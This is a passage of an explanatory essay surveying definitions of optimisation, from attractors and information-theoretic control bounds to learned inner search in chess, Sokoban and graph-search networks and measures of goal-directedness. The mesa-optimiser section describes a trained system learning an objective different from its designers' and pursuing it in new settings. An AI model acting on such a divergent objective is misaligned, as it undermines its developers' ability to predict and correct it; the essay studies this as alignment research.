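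Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict. A small change can give a retargetable system a new target, so a context that happens to make that change will stop the system from pursuing its original one. They give the example of a pattern that works as a computer. Changing its input makes it compute something else, so it is not robust within contexts that alter its input. This is a good reason to expect some conflict, but they leave open how much, which depends on the contexts. If a barrier prevents anything in the surroundings from reaching the input, the system can be easy for its owner to retarget and still robust against everything it is likely to meet.

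### Bottle caps, livers and the size of the target

Daniel Filan, whose examples Flint discusses, pointed out that some definitions would count a bottle cap as an optimiser. The cap keeps water molecules inside the bottle, where they can be arranged in far fewer ways than if they could also leave it.

Flint replies that a capped bottle of water isn't an optimising system because its basin is no larger than its target set. The water starts inside and stays inside, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. The lack of this tendency matters more than the apparent size of the basin. Anyone could make the basin look larger by including states with water outside the bottle, but the water would not move from those states into the target set. The definition would correctly classify the bottle as an optimising system if its cap let molecules in but never out.

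Filan's other example is the liver, which he raised as a problem for Yudkowsky's account. A person working to make money could not do so without a liver, but it would be absurd to call the liver an optimiser for that person's income. Flint answers that the optimising system is the person together with the economy, and that asking which part is doing the optimising may have no answer. He compares it to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

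This avoids the absurd conclusion, but it leaves unanswered a question that people have practical reasons to ask. Flint's own idea of retargetability partly answers it by separating the parts a system needs to reach its target from the parts that determine what the target is. Damage to the liver can stop someone from earning money, but no small change to it would make them pursue a different goal with equal skill, while some changes to their brain might.

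Flint admits that the bank balance in this example has no upper limit, so a person who wants as much money as possible has no final target set to reach. A critical review of *The ground of optimization* argues that a utility function suits agents better than a division into target states and all other states.

The definition doesn't specify how much smaller than the basin the target set must be. Flint calls the universe as a whole an extremely weak optimising system at best, because its target set fills almost the entire basin. The universe tends towards a nearly uniform gas, and nearly all of its possible states look like that.

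Comparing sizes also depends on which variables we include. A program that sets 1,000 bits of memory to zero takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states to one. By the ratio of basin to target, it would be a far stronger optimiser than a program that finds √2 to ten decimal places, and clearing more memory would raise its score further. We have to decide which variables matter before the ratio means anything, just as we have to choose a baseline for Yudkowsky's measure.

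Many ordinary systems meet Flint's definition. A metal bar settles to an even temperature from almost any starting distribution of heat, and does so again if someone reheats one end. The review concludes that Flint has simply defined an attractor. It adds that the clause about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbed system will still reach its target unless the disturbance takes it out of the basin of attraction. In the square-root program, for example, overwriting the estimate is the same as starting from the new value.

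*Defining optimization*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, accepts this consequence: it counts systems with attractors as optimisers and treats agents as the more interesting class within them. The review suggests that agents differ in being able to steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one they are in, so they have to learn. A ball can't do this, because it depends on the shape of one valley. On this view, Flint's definition describes a broad category that includes agents, but doesn't explain what is special about them.

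### Entropy in closed systems

The *entropy* of a system measures uncertainty about which state it is in. If 32 states are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 32, or 5 bits. In general, it is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the state that occurs. A system that reliably moves from many possible states into a few loses entropy.

A tendency towards a small set of states seems to contradict the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of a closed system does not fall. The conflict is sharper if we describe the system in complete detail. In classical mechanics, two different exact states of a closed system never merge into one, so a large set of starting states can't shrink into a small set of final states. Flint defines optimising systems as physically closed, so it might appear that none exist.

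Stating the target for only part of the system avoids this problem. The ball ends up in one place, but friction has turned its energy into heat, so the molecules of the ground and air can now be in more arrangements than before. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, gives the general rule that when a controller starts with no information about the system it acts on, any fall in the system's entropy requires at least an equal rise in the entropy of the controller and its environment. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, a 2025 essay by Daniel C and Aram Ebtekar, describes releasing waste heat as one of three ways to meet this requirement.

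Flint discusses the related problem that a tree in a sealed chamber tends to grow only temporarily, because it will eventually run out of energy, die and decay. He suggests assuming an outside source of power, or calling something an optimising system only up to a stated time. Either would work, and engineers make the same allowance when they say that a thermostat keeps a house warm. But we would still need to say which part of the system the target describes.

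### How much a controller needs to know

A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley without any part of the system detecting where it started, whereas a robot that clears obstacles needs information about where they are. Touchette and Lloyd calculated how much information a controller needs to reduce entropy by a given amount. Their idea of control was close to Flint's idea of optimisation. They write in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) that the usual aim of control is to confine a system to the smallest possible set of states from a wide range of starting conditions.

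Their result covers a single step, in which a controller takes one action and the system moves to a new state:

reduction in entropy ≤ B + I

B is the largest reduction that any controller could achieve from any starting distribution without observing the system. I is the *mutual information* between the starting state and the action, which is the average number of bits by which seeing the action would reduce an onlooker's uncertainty about the starting state.

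Touchette and Lloyd illustrate this with a system that has two states and a controller that can leave it alone or switch it. A coin under a cup works the same way. If heads and tails are equally likely, turning the coin over without looking leaves the uncertainty at 1 bit. No blind action reduces the uncertainty for any other starting probabilities either, so B is 0. Someone who looks first can always leave the coin heads up, using 1 bit of information to remove 1 bit of entropy, the most the bound allows.

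*Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, sets out the proof in a few steps. Take all the occasions on which an observing controller chooses a particular action, a. On those occasions, the results are the same as if a blind controller always chose a and the system started in the states that lead to a. The entropy can therefore fall by at most B. Averaging over all the actions gives

H(X | A) − H(Y | A) ≤ B

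where X is the starting state, A is the action, Y is the final state, and H(X | A) is the average entropy of X once we know the action. The mutual information I is H(X) − H(X | A), so adding it to both sides gives H(X) − H(Y | A) ≤ B + I. Knowing the action can't increase the average uncertainty about the final state, so H(Y) is at least H(Y | A), and the bound follows.

A popular summary of the theorem is that each bit of information gives at most one extra bit of entropy reduction. This is misleading unless B is the largest reduction a blind controller can achieve across all starting distributions. Suppose a computer holds a string of five bits and a controller names a string. If the controller names the right string, the computer's string changes to 00000. Otherwise it changes to one of the 31 non-zero strings at random. If two non-zero strings are equally likely at the start, a controller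 that sees which one it is needs 1 bit of information to reduce the entropy from 1 bit to 0. A blind controller guesses correctly half the time and leaves about 3.5 bits of entropy, so here one bit of information improves the result by about 3.5 bits. The bound still holds, because a blind controller can keep the entropy at 0 when the starting string is certain. B is therefore 0, and the observing controller's reduction of 1 bit is no more than B + I.

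Someone can use the theorem in reverse to infer from results alone that a controller has information. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* uses a gentler version of the game, in which a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged. All 32 strings are equally likely, so the starting entropy is 5 bits. The table gives the final entropy for a controller that sees some of the bits and guesses 1 for the rest.

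| Bits seen | Final entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 |
| 1 | 4.85 |
| 2 | 4.64 |
| 4 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 0 |

In this version B is 1 bit, because a blind guess of 11111 always produces 00000 if the string started as either 11111 or 00000. A controller that reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83 must have at least 1.17 bits of information, though it actually has 4. *Proof Explained* gets a better estimate by changing the starting distribution. If every string starts out ending in 1, the same controller reduces the entropy from 4 bits to 0, so it must have at least 3 bits.

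Sometimes the theorem can't show that an optimiser had any information about its environment. *Goal directed optimisation requires information*, a 2026 essay from Dovetail's research fellowship, gives the example of someone who wants to go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it is dry. If rain and dry weather are equally likely and the person gets it right 99% of the time, they reduce 1 bit of uncertainty to about 0.08. But a person who always stays at home reduces it to 0 without checking the weather, because the outcome is always "did not go out". This makes B at least 1 bit, so the bound can't show that the successful person knew anything about the weather.

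The essay replaces low entropy with closeness to a chosen goal, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, so staying at home no longer counts as success. The new theorem sets a minimum on the information a controller needs, based on how much closer it gets to the goal than a controller without that information could, minus a correction term. If someone always makes the right choice about the umbrella, the correction is zero and the minimum is 1 bit. The new measure is closer to what people usually mean by optimisation, since many worthwhile goals do not involve making the world as predictable as possible. The language models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were used extensively for the proofs, so the result should be checked independently.

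Most optimising systems act over many steps, and Touchette and Lloyd's bound is much weaker for such systems. *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019) points out that the multi-step version guarantees only that *some* strategy obeys the bound. Other strategies may break it, because the formula leaves out what a controller remembers from earlier observations.

A controller can also have information without using it well. In the gentler guessing game, a controller that sees all five bits and names the opposite string has 5 bits of mutual information and achieves nothing. The theorem concerns knowledge of the system's state, but a successful controller also needs actions that suit how the system responds. *Goal directed optimisation requires information* suggests testing for this by restricting the controller's actions. Suppose someone who reliably solves a Rubik's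 cube may no longer turn one face clockwise. Three anticlockwise turns have the same effect, so a person who understands the cube should need at most three times as many moves. If they get stuck, they knew less about how the cube works than their earlier success suggested.

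## Optimisation as search carried out inside a system

Flint's definition depends only on how a system's states change, so it counts even a metal bar settling to a uniform temperature as optimisation. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed a much narrower definition. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through a space of options, such as possible outputs or plans, for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, which can't be determined from behaviour alone because two systems that always act alike may work differently inside.

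Filan's bottle cap runs no algorithm, so under this definition it isn't an optimiser. Its designer was one, because they searched for a shape that would hold water. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system was optimised for from what the system itself optimises for. The cap was optimised to hold water but doesn't itself optimise for anything. The same is generally true of a neural network that labels photographs. Gradient descent adjusted the network until it made few errors, but the network doesn't search for anything when it labels a new picture.

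Training could also produce a network that itself searches. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a *mesa-optimiser* and the training process that produced it the *base optimiser*. Their objectives may differ. Suppose developers reward a program for reaching the door in a series of mazes, and every door is red. The program might learn to search for routes to doors or to red things, and it would behave the same way in those mazes in either case. In a maze with a blue door and red furniture, where it goes would depend on which objective it had learned. Humans are the standard example from nature. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, but people plan for other ends and sometimes decide to have no children.

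If this account is right, finding the search inside a system and identifying its objective would help predict what the system will do in unfamiliar conditions. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that this would be hard, partly because "optimiser" has no general, precise definition.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski thought their definition left out too much. In *Selection vs Control*, he distinguishes two clusters of things people call optimisation. In *selection*, a process can try an option, find out how good it is and discard it, and only the final choice counts. Gradient descent usually works like this, since the poor settings it passes through do no harm. In *control*, a system takes a single path through the world. Every action counts immediately and can change which actions are available later.

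A thermostat is a controller that compares the temperature of a room with a target and switches the heating on or off. It represents its target but never compares alternatives, so Hubinger and colleagues would not call it an optimiser. A heat-seeking missile is a harder case. It may use a simple model of where its target is heading, but Demski supposes, without being sure about real missiles, that it steers by formula rather than comparing possible courses. It would then not meet their definition either, even though it represents an objective and pursues it very effectively.

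A chess program belongs to both clusters. It can't take back a move in a real game, but it chooses each move by trying out many continuations and discarding most of them. Demski writes that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build a powerful one.

| System | Cluster | Searches internally for a high score? |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Neither | No |
| Thermostat | Control | No |
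| Missile that steers by formula | Control | No |
| Gradient descent | Selection | Yes |
| Chess program | Control, using selection | Yes |

The distinction also affects how easily we can measure optimisation power. Gradient descent has an explicit set of options, so we can compare its result with a random choice from that set. A missile makes only one flight, so we have to base the comparison on hypothetical flights.

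Demski could not find an exact boundary between selection and control. He considered defining control as a process in which every step matters, not just the final result. That would make natural selection a form of control, since every generation of a species has to survive, but he still regards it as selection. He suggests that the two terms may describe ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. Wherever the boundary lies, he argues, a system with no search inside it might still steer the world effectively towards something its makers did not want, so checking for inner search would not detect every such system.

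### Fresh search and learned mappings

Beren Millidge makes a different distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, based on when the work of finding an answer takes place. A *direct* optimiser works out a solution to each problem as it arrives, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of moves. An *amortised* optimiser learns a mapping from problems to answers, usually from a large set of examples, then applies it to new problems. "Amortised" refers to spreading the computation needed for learning over many later problems. Amortised methods can be many orders of magnitude faster than solving each problem separately, according to *Tutorial on Amortized Optimization* (Amos, 2023).

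For example, a direct method can find the square root of any positive number by squaring candidates and keeping the one whose square is closest to that number. A very crude learned mapping might be a straight line through two known answers, √1 = 1 and √4 = 2. For 2, the line gives 1.33, close to the true value of 1.41. For 100, it gives 34 instead of 10. The mapping needs only one multiplication and one addition, but its accuracy depends on how near a problem is to the examples.

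Millidge expects direct and amortised optimisers to differ in how predictable they are. With more computing power, a direct optimiser can search further, and there may be no limit to how far its choices depart from its earlier ones. An amortised optimiser with more computing power gets closer to the best guess that its training data support, so its behaviour should stay near its training examples. Many systems combine the two. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, uses a learned network to suggest promising moves and a tree search to examine them. Millidge thinks people also combine them, relying on learned responses in familiar tasks and planning when a problem is new and important enough.

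In these terms, Hubinger and colleagues worried that training a mapping could create a direct optimiser inside it. Millidge thought this would be difficult in networks that take a fixed number of steps to produce each output, because search usually needs repetition and branching.

### Whether training favours inner search

Hubinger and colleagues gave two main reasons to expect inner search. One is that it should generalise better in varied environments. Their model measures optimisation power in bits, as Yudkowsky does. Suppose training can supply P bits, and the network will face N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Producing a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits. Training has to divide whatever remains among all N situations, but the network can apply its own x bits in full to whichever one it meets. The optimisation power available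 in each situation is therefore

(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

If P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², inner search adds more as the number of kinds of situation grows. With two kinds, the best value of x is 1, and inner search raises the total from 500 bits to 500.5. With 20 kinds, the best x is 10 and the total rises from 50 to 55. With 60, the best x is 30 and the total nearly doubles, from about 17 to 32. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable simplifications. The result depends heavily on the assumption that situations have nothing in common. If a rule learned in one situation also helps in others, training does not have to divide its effort as much, and search has less of an advantage.

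Their other reason is that search can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. Listing every turn in a long maze takes a lot of space, whereas a program that finds a path through any maze can be short. If training favours short descriptions, it might produce the path-finding program even when the training data contain only one maze.

Ivan Vendrov disputed this second argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). A short program can be extremely slow. One of the shortest ways to sort a list is to shuffle it until it happens to be in order, which takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average for ten different items. Programmers often accept slow programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. But a network has a fixed number of steps and a fixed amount of memory, and gradient descent looks for the settings that give the best results within those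 limits. Steps and memory used to evaluate candidates that the network will reject are not available for a better set of direct responses. Vendrov therefore thought training was more likely to produce a diffuse collection of rules of thumb than a search process.

Hubinger and colleagues had already accepted part of this. They expected a penalty on running time to discourage inner search, and they thought most networks at the time would be collections of tuned heuristics, since developers spent far more computation on training networks than on running them. Vendrov conceded that search might win in tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes. He also excluded control from his argument, so a network could still pursue a goal as a thermostat does. The remaining dispute is over how strongly gradient descent favours short descriptions and how many real tasks resemble random mazes.

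One reply to Vendrov was that a network can combine search with rules of thumb, using the rules to decide which options to examine. John Wentworth also objected to Vendrov's definition of search as evaluating many candidates. He defines it as any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. By this standard, someone who solves a hard problem by breaking it into parts and looking for analogies is searching, even if they consider only a few complete solutions. Vendrov would not call that very search-like. Their disagreement is partly about the word, but Wentworth's definition identifies something important whatever we call it. Unlike a collection of rules tied to particular tasks, a procedure that accepts new objectives could be applied to a goal that never came up in training.

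Vendrov also doubted that a simple mechanism would make a network easy to predict. His example was a procedure that repeatedly halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. The procedure takes 10 steps to reach 1 from 26, but 111 steps from 27.

In the discussion of his essay, Vendrov guessed that the network that suggests moves in the game-playing program AlphaZero probably didn't search when used alone. He was less sure of this example than of others, because its developers had trained the network to imitate the results of a search. Researchers have since looked inside a very similar network.

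### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with an external tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the tree search and studied the network that proposes moves. The network has 15 layers, which process the position in sequence, and it keeps a separate set of internal numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares.

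"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 chess puzzles that each have a single winning move. It discards the ones that a weaker network could solve, because simple rules might be enough for those, and keeps the ones that Leela, the network being studied, solved. This leaves about 22,500. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to play the knight to g6.

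To test this, they altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's answer but had little effect on the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while replacing the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered position. At layer 10, doing this to the square where the player's *next* move would land had an effect large enough to cut the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the remaining squares in each puzzle had a much smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. (These remaining squares exclude the one where the first move lands and the one with the alteration.)

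Jenner and colleagues also found that, of the about 1.5 million numbers that control how information passes between squares, one often carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this number to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 18%. They also trained a *probe*, a simple model, to identify the player's next move from the activations. It identified the square where the piece would land 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random settings.

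The interventions are stronger evidence than the probe. A probe can find information that a network holds but never uses, whereas if deleting the information changes the move, the network was using it. But the experiment followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so it did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which Jenner and colleagues would require before calling it search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found evidence that the network processes alternative sequences and can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks varies greatly with the position. Neither study identified an explicit objective against which the network scores each line, so Leela's look-ahead resembles search as Hubinger and colleagues define it but does not clearly meet their whole definition.

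### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues developed a type of neural network that plays the game well without being given a model of the game or a planning procedure. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that such networks do better with extra computing time. This suggests that the networks plan, but learned rules of thumb might also benefit from more time.

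Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside one of these networks, trained on puzzles with four boxes and an eight-by-eight grid. They proposed that such a plan might contain, for each square, the direction from which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. They used 3,000 games to train small probes to read these directions from the network's activations. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board, so the network had worked out much of the information itself.

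When drawn on the board as arrows, the readings usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. As the network ran, the paths grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at a time. In one puzzle, the network built an appealing route that would not have worked, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues compare this to a *bidirectional search*, which starts at both ends of a problem and works towards the middle.

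They then altered the activations that represented the plan, and could make the network form and carry out plans they had chosen. The plans appeared at the same stage of training as the ability to benefit from extra time. Together, these findings make it unlikely that the network relies only on a collection of simple responses. They also count against a strong version of Vendrov's view, although Sokoban's generated puzzles are close to the exception he allowed, because one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Millidge's doubts about networks without loops do not apply to this network, because it runs repeatedly on its own earlier activations.

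### Search in graphs

Researchers can more easily tell what algorithm a network has learned when the task is simpler than a game. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to find paths. Each problem consisted of a set of points joined by one-way arrows, a start and a goal, and the network had to name the next point on a path to the goal. The difficulty of a problem depended on its *lookahead*, roughly the number of steps a solver must explore before it can tell the right path from a wrong one.

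The training examples heavily influenced what a network learned. Graphs made by joining points at random rarely need a lookahead of more than one or two, and a network trained on them did badly when the goal was further away. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs in which every lookahead up to 20 was equally common and shortcuts did not help. A six-layer network trained on 883 million of these examples was almost always right, including on the other types of graph.

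They reconstructed how the network worked by changing parts of it and recording which changes affected the answer. For every point, the network stores a list of the other points that can be reached from it. If point 3 can be reached from point 1, and point 5 from point 3, the next layer adds point 5 to the list for point 1. Combining lists can double the distance covered at each layer, so a few layers can search a large graph. The network does this for all points at once and never tries a path and then discards it, so it doesn't fit Demski's description of selection well, even though it solves a search problem exactly.

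A network trained only on lookaheads of up to 12 could also manage 13 and 14, but failed on anything longer. A network of the same design trained on lookaheads of up to 20 had handled longer searches, so the failure came from the training. Larger graphs were also harder to learn, and adding parameters did not help. Letting the network write out intermediate steps made the task easier to learn, but the network still struggled with larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues concluded that making transformers bigger would not enable them to learn robust search through standard training. This is a reasonable reading of their experiments, but the experiments used small networks trained on one task, so they are weak evidence about large models trained in other ways.

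*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) explains why training examples matter so much in a related task, deciding whether two points are connected. It proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve the problem exactly if no two connected points are more than 3ᴸ steps apart (nine steps for two layers). Training examples within this limit push the network towards the exact algorithm, while those beyond it push the network towards a rule of thumb based on how many connections each point has. When Ye and colleagues removed the examples beyond the limit, both the simplified transformer and a standard one learned the exact algorithm. The theory therefore let them control whether training produced an algorithm or a shortcut, which is more than most work on inner search has achieved.

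### When look-ahead does not determine the move

These experiments mostly covered cases where the network succeeded. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network's failures in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They worked out which move each layer would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first, but the network's final output was a different move.

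They called these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them. Leela solved 23,601 puzzles that passed the same filters. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. In one, the network gave a probability of only 5.8% to a move that forces checkmate on the player's next turn.

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the tests from Jenner and colleagues' study and found that look-ahead was still working in these positions, which counts against the obvious explanation that it had failed. The square where the player's next move would land had an unusually large influence, and probes could identify that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Cutting the single connection that carries information back from the later move still made the correct first move less likely.

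Sandmann and colleagues traced the errors to a preference for safe play in the last layers. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. To test this explanation, they used ordinary positions to find a change in the activations that would make the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Applying it just before the final layers recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 more but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved. Changes in random directions had much less effect. The result supports the explanation, though they could not describe exactly how the final layers produce the preference, and they ran the causal tests on only one network.

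Leela's developers train the network to match the results of a tree search. Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average 93% of its effort went to the correct move, so the training objective did not cause the errors. Such positions were probably missing from the training games, in which safe moves are usually sensible. On Millidge's account, we would expect a learned mapping to fail on such positions, even if it has look-ahead inside it. The network also has a separate output that estimates who will win. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose, but it did not determine the choice.

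Someone who knew only that Leela looks ahead would have wrongly predicted that it would play the winning move in all these positions. The original probe's 92% accuracy is consistent with this, because Jenner and colleagues had selected puzzles that Leela solved. Finding the look-ahead did help to change Leela's behaviour, because it ruled out one explanation for the errors and led Sandmann and colleagues to a correction that worked on puzzles they had not used to choose it.

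Research on language models has found something similar. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) looks for signs that a model has settled on a later word before it writes an earlier one that depends on it. English speakers choose between "a" and "an" according to the next word, and Chinese speakers choose a measure word, like "sheet" in "a sheet of paper", to suit the noun. The researchers weakened patterns of activity associated with the planned noun and strengthened patterns from a different sentence, which changed both the measure word and the noun. The effect was about half as large when the patterns could influence the output only directly. In examples that called for "an", the smallest models had few planning patterns. Models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters had many more when they answered correctly than when they did not, so the patterns were a useful sign of a correct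 answer. The largest model had relatively many whether or not it answered correctly.

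## Optimisation as the description that best predicts behaviour

Someone who assumes that Leela wants to win at chess can predict many of its moves without knowing about its layers or activations. This is enough to make Leela an optimiser on the fourth account of optimisation, under which a system optimises to the extent that assuming it has a goal predicts its behaviour better than describing its mechanism does. The system does not need to contain an inner search.

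### The intentional stance

The idea comes from philosophy. Daniel Dennett's 1981 essay *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. Realists think having a particular belief is like having a particular virus, an objective fact about what is inside the person that an observer can only guess at. Interpretationists think it is more like having style or talent.

Dennett distinguishes several strategies for predicting what something will do. In the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. In the *design stance*, we assume it will work as its maker intended. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it should believe and want in its position, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour the intentional stance reliably predicts has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

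Defining goals by how well they predict behaviour seems to make having a goal depend on the observer's limitations. In *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. He argues that they would still miss something "perfectly objective", the patterns in human behaviour that appear only from the intentional stance. Suppose a woman walks to a shop for bread, finds the road closed and takes another route. The Martians could predict both walks molecule by molecule without noticing that they were two ways of getting bread.

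Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that describing a system by its goals adds something when it unites behaviours that no single mechanism explains. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. Describing all these behaviours as seeking food shows what they have in common, which a description of the animal's physiology is unlikely to do. Saying that a thermostat "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees adds little, because one simple mechanism already explains everything it does.

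### Comparing agents with devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a *device*, a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an *agent*, a goal plus the assumption that the system usually acts to achieve it. An observer starts with equal confidence in the two kinds of description, then sees how probable each makes the observed behaviour:

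probability of an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

A is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents the observer considers, with more weight on descriptions that were more plausible to begin with. D is the same average for devices.

A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because saying that it "wants" to reach the ground would still leave its curved path unexplained. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe as either. The network that suggests moves for AlphaGo is much easier to describe as an agent, even when it is used without tree search. A description of its mechanism would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

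Suppose an animal takes ten steps, nine towards food and one away. A device that chose each step by flipping a coin would produce that exact sequence with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.00098. A food-seeker that errs one time in ten would produce it with probability 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 0.039, about 40 times as high. But the observer also had to pick food from all the things an animal might want. If there were 32 equally plausible goals, specifying food takes 5 bits, which reduces the odds in favour of the food-seeker from 40 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. The observer subtracts those 5 bits only once, while every further step at the same success rate adds about 0.53 bits of evidence on average. After 100 steps, 90 of them towards food, the evidence would favour the food-seeker over the coin by 48 bits.

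A coin is a weak alternative explanation, though. Orseau and colleagues let a device have any fixed tendency in each situation it can distinguish, and let an agent have any error rate. A simplified version of their calculation, which ignores the penalty for specifying the goal, gives the ten steps a probability of 1/110 for a food-seeker. If the food was always on the left, a device that merely tends to go left also gives 1/110, so the evidence favours neither. If the food was on each side five times and the device can't detect it, the device gives 1/2,310 and the odds for a food-seeker are 21 to 1. If the device can respond to the food's position, it gives 1/180 and the odds fall to 1.6 to 1. Nine steps out of ten towards the food can therefore be good evidence of a goal or no evidence, depending on whether the food moved and which tendencies the observer allows a device to have.

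Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a walled grid. The agents they considered each had the goal of reaching one of four coloured balloons. The devices moved according to what was in front of them and the direction of their last move. The odds below follow from the probabilities they report.

| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
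| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient route gives stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because it is longer and so contains more moves that a goal helps to explain. Neither kind of description predicts the random path well, and the device description's small lead there is only weak evidence about the triangle.

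### How much a goal helps to predict

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score for goal-directedness rather than a choice between two categories. The score, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by assuming it has a particular goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

An observer who assumes that a mouse wants cheese still has to decide how good it is at getting cheese. For every level of success the mouse could have, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. For a single decision, this gives

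probability of an action ∝ e^(β × expected utility of the action)

where ∝ means "in proportion to" and β stands for skill. At β = 0 the mouse chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes almost certain to make the best choice. The observer uses whichever β best predicts what the mouse actually does. The score is the average logarithm of the probability this gives to the mouse's choices, minus the same average for random choice.

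In their example, a mouse can tell whether cheese is to its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best β is ln 2, which predicts the 80% exactly. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random choice, so the score is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for a choice between two options. The food-seeking animal with a 90% success rate would score 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits, which is the average evidence each further step provided.

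Doubling every utility halves the best β and leaves the score unchanged. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the utilities predict its behaviour just as well when β is negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving the score a minus sign in such cases if the distinction matters.

One test of the measure used a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without being blown over a cliff. The score fell as the agent acted at random more often. It also fell when the goal was made larger, even though the agent still behaved perfectly, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. When the score was calculated for whichever goal best fitted the agent's behaviour, it stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest part of the enlarged goal, so a narrower goal predicted its path better than the one its designers had set.

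A theorem in the same work shows that if a system can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for goals about tomorrow must be at least as high as its score for goals about next week. An observer can therefore find evidence of a goal without waiting until next week, but can't always tell from behaviour whether it is the system's final goal or a step towards one.

### Whether the system would adapt

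A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as anything an engineer could choose, so judged by what it does, it looks like a perfect agent. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that Orseau and colleagues' method could mistake such a rock for an agent because it uses only what a system actually does. They add that the method works poorly when a system makes only one simple choice, since the description "it goes left" is already about as short as possible.

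One alternative is to define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects, provided it had a chance to find out about the change. An engineer would choose a larger rock for a wider pipe, but the rock itself would stay the same size.

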